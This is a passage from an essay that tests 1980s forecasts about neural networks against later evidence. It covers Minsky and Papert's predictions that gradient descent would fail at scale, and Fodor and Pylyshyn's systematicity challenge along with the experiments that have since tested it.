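Three things that now seem central are absent from all of these texts. One is the scale and source of the training data. Nobody in this group suggested that a network might learn from a large share of everything people had written, with no one labelling the examples. These researchers did expect experience to matter. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that the more experience a network has, the less its starting state matters and the more it reflects its environment. But Hinton's network learned from 100 facts, while GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words.

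The PDP group built a separate model for each ability, such as recognizing words or forming past tenses, rather than one network for many tasks. Rumelhart and McClelland said they were not yet able to produce "the supermodel" that would join them. In "the best of all worlds" the separate models might prove to be approximations to a single underlying one, but they thought it likelier that each was exploring a different part of the territory. Sejnowski came closer to predicting a general-purpose network. He noted that the cortex has a similar structure everywhere, and took this to suggest a general-purpose style of computation that runs "from sensory processing to the most abstract reasoning". He was writing about brains and called the matter an experimental question, but the idea has turned out to be right for machines, since the transformer now handles text, images and sound.

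Rumelhart, McClelland, Smolensky and their colleagues did not predict when general intelligence would arrive, or even when networks would be useful, and their cautions suggest that they would have refused to. McClelland and colleagues described the development of their models as "still in its infancy". Rumelhart and McClelland called their work on language and problem solving "preliminary" and wrote that their explorations had "just begun". Smolensky thought it too early for "definitive assessments" of the approach. Rumelhart and McClelland promised only that the work on higher thought would take them "somewhat further toward an understanding of the microstructure of cognition".

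## The claim that large networks could not be trained

Smolensky doubted in 1988 that networks could manage high-level thought. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert expected a more basic problem with training them. That year they reissued *Perceptrons* with a new epilogue, largely a reply to the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes, and in it they predicted how gradient descent would fail as networks grew.

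Minsky and Papert had suspected this for two decades. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's scheme, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got worse "very rapidly" on harder ones, and making them larger or running them longer seldom helped much. They saw no value in experiments that ignored limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

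The demonstrations of 1986 looked to Papert like more of the same. In his essay on the Daily Papert site, he suggested that connectionist theory might be "built on quicksand", because it rested on toy problems and nobody had shown that performance would hold up at a realistic size. Fields, deputy director of research at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, agreed that this was an open question, even though DARPA was sponsoring the new research. He called its neural network programme a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and said the theory was too weak to support that belief.

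### Seven forecasts from the epilogue

In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, Minsky and Papert describe two ways to extend the small networks of the day. One was to scale up a single network, but they expected this to meet "theoretical obstacles" to keeping gradient descent effective on "larger, deeper nets". They also doubted that remedies such as annealing, which adds randomness and slowly reduces it, would help much. They conjectured that no such procedure would work very well on large networks, except for problems of "low order in some appropriate sense". The other way, which they preferred, was to combine many smaller networks into a larger organization.

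They also gave reasons why scaling up would fail. Gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum. A large problem has too many examples to use at every step, so the program has to estimate the gradient from a sample, and the sampling noise would overwhelm the signal. The weights would have to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Multilayer networks would also be "no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons", where connectedness means that a figure is all in one piece.

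| Forecast of 1988 | Kind of claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent will meet theoretical obstacles on "larger, deeper nets" | Method | Partly right |
| It will work very well on large networks only for problems of "low order in some appropriate sense" | Method | Too vague to score |
| Local minima will trap it | Method | Wrong |
| Sampling noise will drown the signal | Method | Wrong |
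| Weights will grow exponentially with the size of the problem | Method | Wrong |
| Researchers will have to combine small networks instead of enlarging one | Method | Wrong |
| Multilayer networks will be no better than perceptrons at connectedness | Possibility | Wrong |

### Order, and the trouble with parity

In the 1969 book, a perceptron takes a weighted vote among detectors, each of which looks at some of the points in a picture. The order of a task is the smallest number k for which some perceptron can do the task using detectors that each look at no more than k points. The idea grew out of earlier work, since *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) already classified geometrical properties by the kind of computation they require.

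Some tasks that look hard have a low order. A figure fails to be convex exactly when some point outside it lies between two of its points, so detectors that look at three points each are enough to test for convexity. Connectedness has a much higher order. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs detectors that each look at many hundreds of points. Parity has the highest possible order. The online course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* explains that its order on n bits is n, which means at least one detector has to look at every bit.

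This is because knowing only some of the bits doesn't help to predict the answer. Suppose the first two bits of a three-bit string are 1 and 0. The number of ones is odd if the third bit is 0 and even if it is 1, so the odds are still 50:50. The same is true for someone who knows 29 bits out of 30. In a majority vote, by contrast, each bit shifts the odds a little, and a learner can add up these small hints.

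Writing parity as a weighted vote also shows where exponential weights come from. For two bits the vote is

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂,

which is the hand-built XOR network again, with the product x₁x₂ as its hidden unit. For three bits it is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃.

A detector connected to k bits has the weight (−2)ᵏ⁻¹. Thirty bits would take more than a billion detectors, and the largest weight would be about 537 million times the size of the smallest.

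Computing parity takes far fewer hidden units if each one can count across the whole string. Rumelhart and colleagues described a network that uses n hidden units to tell whether an odd number of n inputs are on. The first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered hidden units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If five inputs are on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if six are on, it is 0. For 30 bits, 30 hidden units are enough, and every connection has a weight of +1 or −1.

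A modest network can represent the parity of 30 bits, but gradient descent might not find the weights to do it. The number of possible inputs grows from 4 for two bits to 1,024 for ten and 1,073,741,824 for thirty. Papert counted the XOR network's 558 sweeps as 2,232 repetitions, one for each pattern shown, and asked whether this was "smart or stupid". Another network in the same chapter needed 45,200 repetitions for four bits. That is 20 times as many for two extra bits, or about 4.5 times per bit. At that rate, 30 bits would take around 4 × 10²¹ repetitions, though two results from different networks are a weak basis for extrapolation.

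Papert wanted a theory of *tasks* that would explain such numbers. This was reasonable in 1988, and it was unclear whether parity was typical of the tasks people cared about.

### Working examples as a reply

The connectionists replied mainly by citing their experience. Rumelhart reported that training time grew roughly linearly with the size of the problem. Hinton was more pessimistic in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), estimating that training time on a serial computer grew with roughly the cube of the number of weights. One pass through the network takes time proportional to the number of weights, a bigger network needs proportionally more examples to use its capacity, and he found that the number of times the weights had to change also grew in proportion. The two reports are compatible if Rumelhart was measuring training time by the number of weight changes. But cubic growth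 would be a serious obstacle, since a network ten times larger would take a thousand times longer to train.

The best-known example was NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It took seven letters at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,629 weights, counting each unit's threshold as one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it on a transcript of 1,024 words. After 50,000 word presentations, which took about 12 hours on a VAX minicomputer, it got 95 percent of the sounds right, and 78 percent on a further passage from the same speaker.

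DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written pronunciation rules, did better than NETtalk. But DECtalk had taken years to develop, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg had built NETtalk in a summer. Nobody could show that training had found the best possible weights for NETtalk, but training from different random starting points gave different weights and similar performance, so if there were local minima, many of them were good enough.

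NETtalk was good evidence that gradient descent could handle a messy, practical task. It was weaker evidence against the 1988 conjecture, because the sound of an English letter depends mostly on a few neighbouring letters. Minsky and Papert could have accepted all these results and still called the problem low-order.

Minsky softened his position on speed. He told an interviewer that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s and that a million was now "not so bad". He still doubted whether the new networks could solve any difficult problem.

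### What happened when networks grew

AlexNet had about 3,200 times as many weights as NETtalk, and GPT-3 had more than nine million times as many. Gradient descent trained both, so size alone does not make the method fail. Later measurements show that performance improves with size in a regular way.

Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that is high when the network gives a low probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. A scaling law is a measured relation between a network's error and its size, its data or the computation used in training. Researchers at Bell Labs had fitted learning curves to much smaller networks in 1993. When data and computation were plentiful, the transformers' loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number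 of weights. Doubling the network therefore lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and this held over several orders of magnitude. In 1969 Minsky and Papert had observed that more size and running time didn't usually help much, but for transformers trained on text, it helped every time.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) refined the picture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 networks and fitted the loss with

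L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. They concluded that size and data should grow together, at about 20 pieces of text per weight. Each piece costs an amount of computation proportional to the number of weights, so the total grows with the square of the network's size. That is worse than a linear reading of Rumelhart's remark and a good deal better than Hinton's cube. Hinton had allowed for many passes through the data, whereas GPT-3 saw most of its text less than once or only a few times.

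Papert had compared networks to "brute force" search programs, which "scale very badly", and the comparison had some merit. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the best use of computation, the loss fell only in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation. Gradient descent kept working on large networks, but the improvement was expensive and depended on chips and budgets that nobody in the 1988 argument expected.

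### The obstacle in deep networks

Depth caused more trouble than size. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, 2015) compared two plain networks, with 20 and 56 layers, on the same set of small photographs. The deeper network made more errors, even on the pictures it had trained on. It would have matched the smaller network if 20 of its layers had been copies of the smaller network's layers and the other 36 had passed the result along unchanged. Gradient descent did not find a solution that good.

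Minsky and Papert had warned of this kind of failure. Kaiming He and his colleagues found a simple remedy. They added connections that carry the input of each block of layers around the block, so that the block only has to learn a correction to its input. A block can then pass its input along unchanged by learning a correction of zero, which is easy. They trained a 152-layer network this way, and the transformer uses the same kind of connections.

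The first forecast is therefore partly right. Deeper networks were hard to train, and in the early 1990s other researchers showed that the error signal can shrink towards zero as it travels back through many steps. Minsky and Papert took such obstacles as a reason to stop enlarging single networks, but a change of design overcame them.

### Local minima in many dimensions

Minsky and Papert were right that gradient descent comes with no general guarantee. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proved that even for a network of three on-off units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. But the theorem concerns the hardest possible set of examples, which may be nothing like photographs or text.

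Intuitively, large networks might suffer less from local minima than small ones because the error surface has more directions in which it can curve down. A point where the slope is zero is a local minimum only if the surface curves up in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, such a point would have one chance in 2¹⁸⁶²⁹ of being a local minimum in a network with NETtalk's 18,629 weights.

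Real error surfaces are not coin flips, but Dauphin, Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014). They used statistical physics and experiments with small networks to argue that points of zero slope with a high error are nearly always saddle points, from which some direction still leads down. True local minima tend to have an error close to the lowest on the surface. Saddle points can still slow training for a long time, but that is a different problem from the one forecast.

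Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017) tested this claim most directly in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs with random ones and trained standard image networks on the result. The networks reached zero training error. Because the random labels had no pattern to discover, the networks must have memorized them one by one, and local minima did not prevent this. The networks had more weights than examples, which seems to be an important part of the explanation. Yves Chauvin's XOR experiments with extra hidden units gave a hint of this in 1986, but they were too small to be convincing.

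### Noisy gradients

Estimating a gradient from a sample does add noise. Averaging over B examples shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√B, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. But the forecast leaves out how noise partly cancels over many steps. If the true gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction for T small steps, its effect adds up to about T times that of one step, while independent noise adds up to only about √T times. After 10,000 steps, the signal has grown 100 times as much as the noise. The program can therefore take inaccurate steps that need little computation and still move in roughly the right direction.

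The noise may even help. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017) compared using small samples at each training step with using about a tenth of the training data. The networks trained with large samples fitted the training examples about equally well but did worse on new ones. Keskar and colleagues proposed that noise pushes a network out of narrow valleys in the error surface and into wide ones, where small differences between old and new examples matter less.

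This benefit may not depend on noise itself. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum, Pope and colleagues (2021) trained an image network on all the examples at every step, and matched the usual results once they had added other ways to favour smooth solutions. In either case, the noise did not overwhelm the training signal.

### How large the weights became

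The connectionists had themselves produced an example of exponential weights. The *Nature* paper of 1986 includes a network that learned to tell whether a string of six bits is symmetrical about its middle, using only two hidden units. Each hidden unit gives opposite weights to the two bits of a mirror pair, so that matching bits cancel. The weights for the three pairs were in the ratio 1:2:4, so that a mismatch in one pair could not cancel a mismatch in another. A string of 30 bits has 15 pairs, so the same scheme would make the largest weight 16,384 times the smallest. Minsky and Papert had made the general point in 1969, when they found tasks for which the ratio grows even faster than exponentially and warned of trouble beyond about 20 points.

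A larger network can avoid this by giving each mirror pair two hidden units of its own, one for each way the pair can mismatch. All the weights into these units can then be +1 or −1. A 30-bit input needs 30 hidden units in this design instead of two. Large networks have plenty of units, and their makers usually add a penalty that keeps weights small.

Modern practice shows how little precision the weights need. In *GPTQ* (2022), Frantar, Ashkboos, Hoefler and Alistarh took language models with about 175 billion weights and rounded each weight to three or four bits, with very little loss of accuracy. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. Groups of weights share a scale, so the full range is somewhat wider, but it shows nothing like exponential growth.

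### One large network or many small ones

Papert had a further argument for splitting networks up, which he called the cost of superposition. XOR combines two tasks, saying yes to 10 and saying yes to 01, and each is much easier to learn by itself. He and Minsky had proved that in some situations the combined task can be harder than the separate ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert did not claim that this always happens, but he thought connectionists should assume that it might until they had shown otherwise. (The larger argument, that a mind needs many different mechanisms, is a separate matter.)

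GPT-3 is strong evidence against the forecast, because its developers could train it without splitting it into smaller networks. It learned to translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from the same stream of text, and it used every weight in every prediction. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was also trained as a single network that uses all of them in every prediction.

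Many of the leading models are nonetheless partly divided into smaller networks. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small trained router picks a few of them for each piece of text. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini, Maziarz and colleagues, 2017) described such networks with up to 137 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each piece of text. In each of its mixture-of-experts layers, the router chooses eight of 256 experts, and one more is always active.

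The mixture-of-experts design does little to vindicate Minsky and Papert. They wanted a variety of small networks because they thought one method could not train a large one, whereas the experts in a mixture all have the same design, and gradient descent trains them together with the router as one network. The experts also don't divide the work as separate specialists would. "Mixtral of Experts", which describes a model with eight experts per layer, examined which experts handled which texts and found no obvious division by subject. The experts seemed to respond more to the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code.

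Networks use experts to save computation. Minsky and Papert had already identified the waste in their 1969 introduction, where they observed that a parallel machine has to compute all its detectors, although only "a minute fraction" may matter for any particular decision. A well-planned sequential process could decide what to compute next and skip the rest, which is roughly what a router does. Minsky and Papert were right about this waste, but in 1988 they were wrong about what it would take to train a large network.

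### Connectedness

The forecast about connectedness is unusually easy to test because computer scientists have used a closely related task, Pathfinder, as a benchmark. The network must determine whether two marked dots in a picture of dashed curves lie on the same curve. At 128 by 128 pixels, with the picture fed in as a sequence of 16,384 numbers, early transformers did no better than chance. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) then solved it in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, using a network of a different design trained by gradient descent.

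A narrower version of the claim might be true. Many theorists suspect that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units cannot decide whether a figure is connected in pictures of unlimited size, though nobody has proved it. But Minsky and Papert compared multilayer networks with perceptrons, and multilayer networks have clearly done better.

### Where gradient descent still fails

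Parity itself has turned out to be about as hard as Minsky and Papert thought. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) studied a version in which the learner isn't told which bits count. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, each giving a different rule. The paper proves that the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct. The part that depends on the rule is typically at most about 2⁻¹⁵ of the whole, or one part in 32,768. To average the sampling noise below that level, a program needs roughly 2³⁰ examples, as many as there are possible inputs. At around 30 bits, the networks in the paper's experiment did no better than guessing.

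On this task, then, noise does overwhelm the signal. The result applies to gradient descent in particular, because another method solves the problem easily. Each example is an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can usually identify which bits count from somewhat more than 30 examples.

Networks can learn the rule, though slowly, if only a few of the bits matter. Barak, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the number of training steps grew roughly as n^k, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number that matter. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

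Order seems to matter here, and mathematicians have since found a more exact version of it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, define the "leap" of a task as the largest number of new inputs that the learner has to combine at once, with no partial success along the way. They show that training time depends on the leap for certain simple networks and data. Let each input be +1 or −1. The product x₁x₂x₃ is a parity of three bits and has a leap of 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but has a leap of only 1, because a network can learn the first term, use it to find the second, and then find the third. The 1969 definition of order would not distinguish these two functions, because both involve a detector that looks at three points.

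Natural tasks seem to have many such steps. Claude Shannon measured one case, predicting the next letter of English text, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Someone who knows only how common each letter is has 4.14 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Knowing the previous letter reduces this to 3.56 bits, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. Each added letter of context improves the prediction, whereas knowing some of the bits in a parity problem doesn't help predict the answer until all of them are known.

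Photographs are similar. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge trained a network that added up evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, without using the patches' positions. The right label was among its top five guesses 87.6 percent of the time, better than AlexNet. The network is close to what Minsky and Papert called a diameter-limited perceptron, except that it learned its own detectors. They had proved that such a machine can't determine whether a figure is connected, but it can apparently still identify the objects in many photographs.

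A patch of that size contains 1,089 pixels, so the task is not obviously of low order in the original sense. It is plainly easy in the sense that it offers many small hints. The 1988 conjecture allowed either reading. Because Minsky and Papert did not say which sense of "order" applied, or whether vision or language would qualify, any success with a large network could count as proof that the problem had been easy, and the second forecast cannot be properly judged.

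Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a network can learn the parity of a long string efficiently if its training examples include the intermediate results. After each bit, the network records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so each step is only an XOR. Rumelhart and his colleagues had described this pencil-and-paper method for multiplication. The theorem does not show that a network would discover the intermediate steps without being given them.

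### Yuxi Liu's verdict

Yuxi Liu's *The Perceptron Controversy* (2024), the most thorough recent assessment of these forecasts, calls their shared idea the "anti-scaling hypothesis" and concludes that later events disproved nearly all of them. That conclusion is correct for five of the seven forecasts in the table, and mixtures of experts don't change it. Anyone who took the epilogue as practical advice in 1988 and gave up on enlarging single networks would have missed the most productive method in AI.

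"Nearly all" gives the winners a little too much credit on the other two points. Deep networks really were hard to train, and fixing that took a change of design. The conjecture about order was too vague to disprove, and the precise results that now exist support something close to it.

Minsky and Papert were also right to complain that "virtually nothing has been proved" about the problems on which backpropagation works efficiently and dependably. They objected to the statement by Rumelhart and colleagues that it "leads to solutions in virtually every case". That statement is wrong as a claim about all learnable tasks, since 30-bit parity is a counterexample. But for the kinds of task that people were likely to try, it has held up far better than anyone then had grounds to expect.

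## The claim that networks cannot explain structured thought

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, argued that human thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that a theory without such parts cannot explain why thinking is so orderly. Minsky and Papert had doubted that anyone could train large networks, but better training would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection.

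Fodor and Pylyshyn used the term "systematicity" to mean that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and likewise for countless other pairs of related thoughts. Systematicity depends on compositionality, which means that a word or concept contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. If "loves" meant something different in each of those two sentences, understanding one would not help anyone understand the other.

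### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. A system that uses rules to build its thoughts from reusable symbols is systematic automatically.
3. A network can be systematic, but nothing about being a network makes it so.
4. Therefore the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts. At most, networks are the machinery on which the mind's symbol system runs.

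Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the claim that thought is systematic by comparing native speakers with somebody who has memorized a phrase book. A tourist might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected most animals' thought to be systematic too. An unsystematic animal would be "aRb sighted but bRa blind", so a trainer could teach it to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

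A small language shows why symbols make systematicity automatic. Let a stand for John, b for the girl and R for "loves". The only rule is that a sentence consists of a name, then R, then a name, so two names give four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that uses this rule can form all four, and it would need an extra rule to exclude only bRa. If it learns a third name, it can form nine sentences.

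A network could instead have one unit for each sentence. Someone could build it with any subset of the four units, which makes 16 possible networks, and nothing in the design favours the one with all four. This is easy to miss because the labels "aRb" and "bRa" share their letters, but the labels are only there for the reader, and the network would run the same without them. As Fodor and Pylyshyn put it, on connectionist principles any collection of causally connected states "is a possible mind". A network might draw the conclusion "John went to the store" from premises about two people or four people but not three, or only from premises acquired on a Tuesday.

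Spreading each thought over many units does not solve the problem by itself, because the resulting pattern can still lack meaningful parts. In 1987, Hinton suggested that a network could use features such as "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that these two features are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". Hinton's family-tree network had the same weakness, since it used one unit for Colin in a question and an unrelated unit in an answer.

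Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated "implementation" with the VAX, the minicomputer on which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk. Electrically, a VAX is a network of elements that switch on when their input is strong enough. But nobody would explain a payroll program by describing those elements, because what matters is the symbols the program manipulates. If brains are networks in the same sense, psychologists can go on studying symbols and leave the networks to biologists.

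Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, a property called productivity. Rumelhart and McClelland had questioned this because people soon get lost in nested clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow other long chains of clauses, such as the one in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they based their case on systematicity instead, because it led to the same conclusion from a premise that was harder to deny.

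### A forecast and an explanation claim

Readers often take the 1988 paper to predict that networks will not behave systematically, and a network that behaved systematically would refute that prediction. The paper can also be read as claiming that networks would not *explain* systematicity even if they had it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that because networks have no structured representations, "gaps in cognitive competence should proliferate arbitrarily". This sounds like the forecast, but it applies only to networks without structured representations, and they accepted that some networks could have them. They wrote that it was "perfectly possible" to build only networks that have a bRa unit whenever they have an aRb unit. They objected that the result would then be due to the designer, not the theory. They argued that a theory of the mind has to explain why nature produces only systematic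 minds, and for that "it's not enough just to stipulate systematicity".

They were therefore mainly making the explanation claim. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, clarify the difference with a thought experiment about the same four-sentence language. Suppose every mind in a population understands exactly those four sentences. A list of the four would reproduce their behaviour perfectly, and might be the most efficient method for such a tiny language. But the list doesn't explain why every mind understands all four sentences and none understands only three.

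### Smolensky's way of binding words to roles

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there were "no serious proposals" for putting structured representations into networks, which was unfair even then. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford pointed out that connectionists had made numerous attempts since at least 1981, and concluded that structure could not be the main disagreement. Smolensky made the most thorough attempt, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn and set out in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

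His method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with something filling it. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. Each filler and each role has its own pattern of activity. Take these invented patterns:

- John: (1, 2)
- the girl: (3, 1)
- lover: (1, 1)
- loved: (1, −1)

To bind John to the role of lover, the network multiplies each number in John's pattern by each number in the role's pattern, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). This is the tensor product of the two patterns. Binding the girl to the role of loved gives (3, −3, 1, −1) in the same way. The pattern for the whole sentence is the sum of the two bindings, (4, −2, 3, 1). ("Loves" is the same in all four sentences, so the example leaves it out.)

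| Sentence | Pattern over four units |
|---|---|
| aRa: John loves John | (2, 0, 4, 0) |
| aRb: John loves the girl | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| bRa: the girl loves John | (4, 2, 3, −1) |
| bRb: the girl loves the girl | (6, 0, 2, 0) |

If the network had simply added John's pattern to the girl's, it would have got (4, 3) for both aRb and bRa, and the result would not have shown who loves whom. With tensor products the two sentences have different patterns, and the network can recover the parts. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), it splits the pattern into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplies each pair by the lover pattern entry by entry, adds the products, and halves the sum. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is John. Using the loved pattern instead gives (3, 1), the girl. The recovery is exact because the two role patterns are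 at right angles to each other.

The four sentences are now connected, as they would not be if each had its own unit. Adding aRa to bRb gives (8, 0, 6, 0), and so does adding aRb to bRa, so any three of the patterns determine the fourth. Smolensky showed that a set of structures like this one must have such a dependence, whatever patterns represent the bindings. Because of this dependence, a memory that stores sentences by adding their patterns together cannot distinguish "John loves himself and the girl loves herself" from "John and the girl love each other".

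Tensor products also require many units. A filler with 100 units and a role with 10 need 1,000 binding units, and placing the result inside a larger structure multiplies the number again. Many earlier schemes turned out to be special cases of tensor products. NETtalk, for example, gave each of its seven letter positions a separate group of input units, which amounts to a tensor product where every role has its own units.

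Smolensky denied that this made his networks a mere implementation of symbolic AI. Although the patterns have parts, he held that symbolic rules only approximate how the network processes them.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's answer

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin presented the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot account for systematicity, they are no basis for a theory of thought, but if they account for it by using processes that respond to the parts of representations, they implement a symbol system. Smolensky hoped to avoid both conclusions, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that he had not.

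One of Fodor and McLaughlin's objections was that the parts of Smolensky's representations exist in the mathematical description but do not cause anything. Writing "John loves the girl" requires writing "John", so the word is available to affect whatever happens next. But John's pattern (1, 2) does not appear in (4, −2, 3, 1). The 4 is the sum of 1 from John and 3 from the girl, and only the total affects other units.

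This seems too strict as a general principle. If a network reliably recovers John's pattern from the sum and acts on the result, it is responding to that part, even though the pattern never appears separately in the sum.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, explains that it rests on a principle of necessity, which requires the theory to make systematicity a law, so that minds of this kind could not have turned out otherwise. Showing that a network *can* be systematic is not enough. Smolensky chose to use the same pattern for John in both roles, and he could have chosen differently. Hadley doubted that any existing network would pass this test.

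Symbol systems may not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who side with Fodor and Pylyshyn, concede in a footnote that a grammar can put a and b into different classes and allow only a in the first position, so that it produces aRb but never bRa. They reply that such a grammar needs an extra distinction, so a symbol system is systematic unless someone adds one. This makes systematicity the simplest option for a symbol system but not a necessary one, and a connectionist could try to show that networks tend to learn it too.

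The philosophical debate then stalled. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by five sets of researchers that were supposed to show that networks can explain structured thought, and says it was generally unclear whether the models did so.

### Lake and Baroni's experiments

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time, to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. After training on a random 80 percent of about 21,000 commands, the networks got more than 99 percent of the rest right. Then Lake and Baroni trained them on the command "jump" by itself and on all the commands that did not contain "jump". A person who knows how to "walk twice" and learns "jump" can "jump twice". The best network got only about 1 percent of the new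 commands containing "jump" right.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had described just this kind of gap. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that newer architectures alone did not close it.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a possible remedy in *Nature*. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. Each problem was a miniature language in which four nonsense words stood for coloured discs and three others were instructions for rearranging or repeating them. In one such language, "dax" might mean red, "fep" blue and "kiki" green. If "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones, "kiki blicket" should mean three green ones. The network received the examples and the question as one string, and its weights did not change during the test.

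The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 of these problems. On the main test, people gave the answer the rules required about 81 percent of the time. The version of the network that followed the rules best, which Lake and Baroni called the algebraic model, appeared to be perfectly systematic. They concluded that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

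### New tests of the 2023 network

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the algebraic model with Lake and Baroni's examples, but replaced the question with 100 randomly generated ones from the same language. They tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The assignment should make no difference to a systematic learner. The model was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

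Even a small change to a question could make the model fail. The language has rules for "surround" (put the first colour on both sides of the second), "thrice" (repeat three times) and "after" (reverse the order of two groups), so "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The model had handled a very similar question in the original study, but it got this one right in only 46 percent of the assignments. When yellow was the colour it had not seen combined with the rules, the figure fell to 16 percent.

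Part of that failure can be judged less harshly, because many of the wrong answers would be correct if "surround" put red on both sides of everything that follows it. Counting those answers as correct raises the score to 70 percent. Shuffling the examples raises it further, to 86 percent, though the order of the examples should not matter to a systematic learner either.

The model also failed on rules just outside its training. It had been trained on rules that produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. It could not reliably copy an answer of one or nine discs even when that answer was among its examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions without any rules that produced four discs, and these versions could not reliably handle such rules.

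Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found a different problem with the original evidence. Of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni used for validation, 179 had a combination of rules that also occurred in training, ignoring which nonsense word stood for which rule. The network might therefore have remembered the combination and only had to work out which word went with each rule. On the three languages where it did worst, it answered 41, 52 and 54 percent of the questions correctly. In one of them, it kept treating a word for "twice" as "thrice". These are the worst results out of 200, so they show that gaps exist but not that they are common.

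Together these tests refute the claim that the 2023 network is perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the same questions, so we don't know how people would do. They strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and this seems very likely for the missing rule with four discs.

### How far the results apply to large language models

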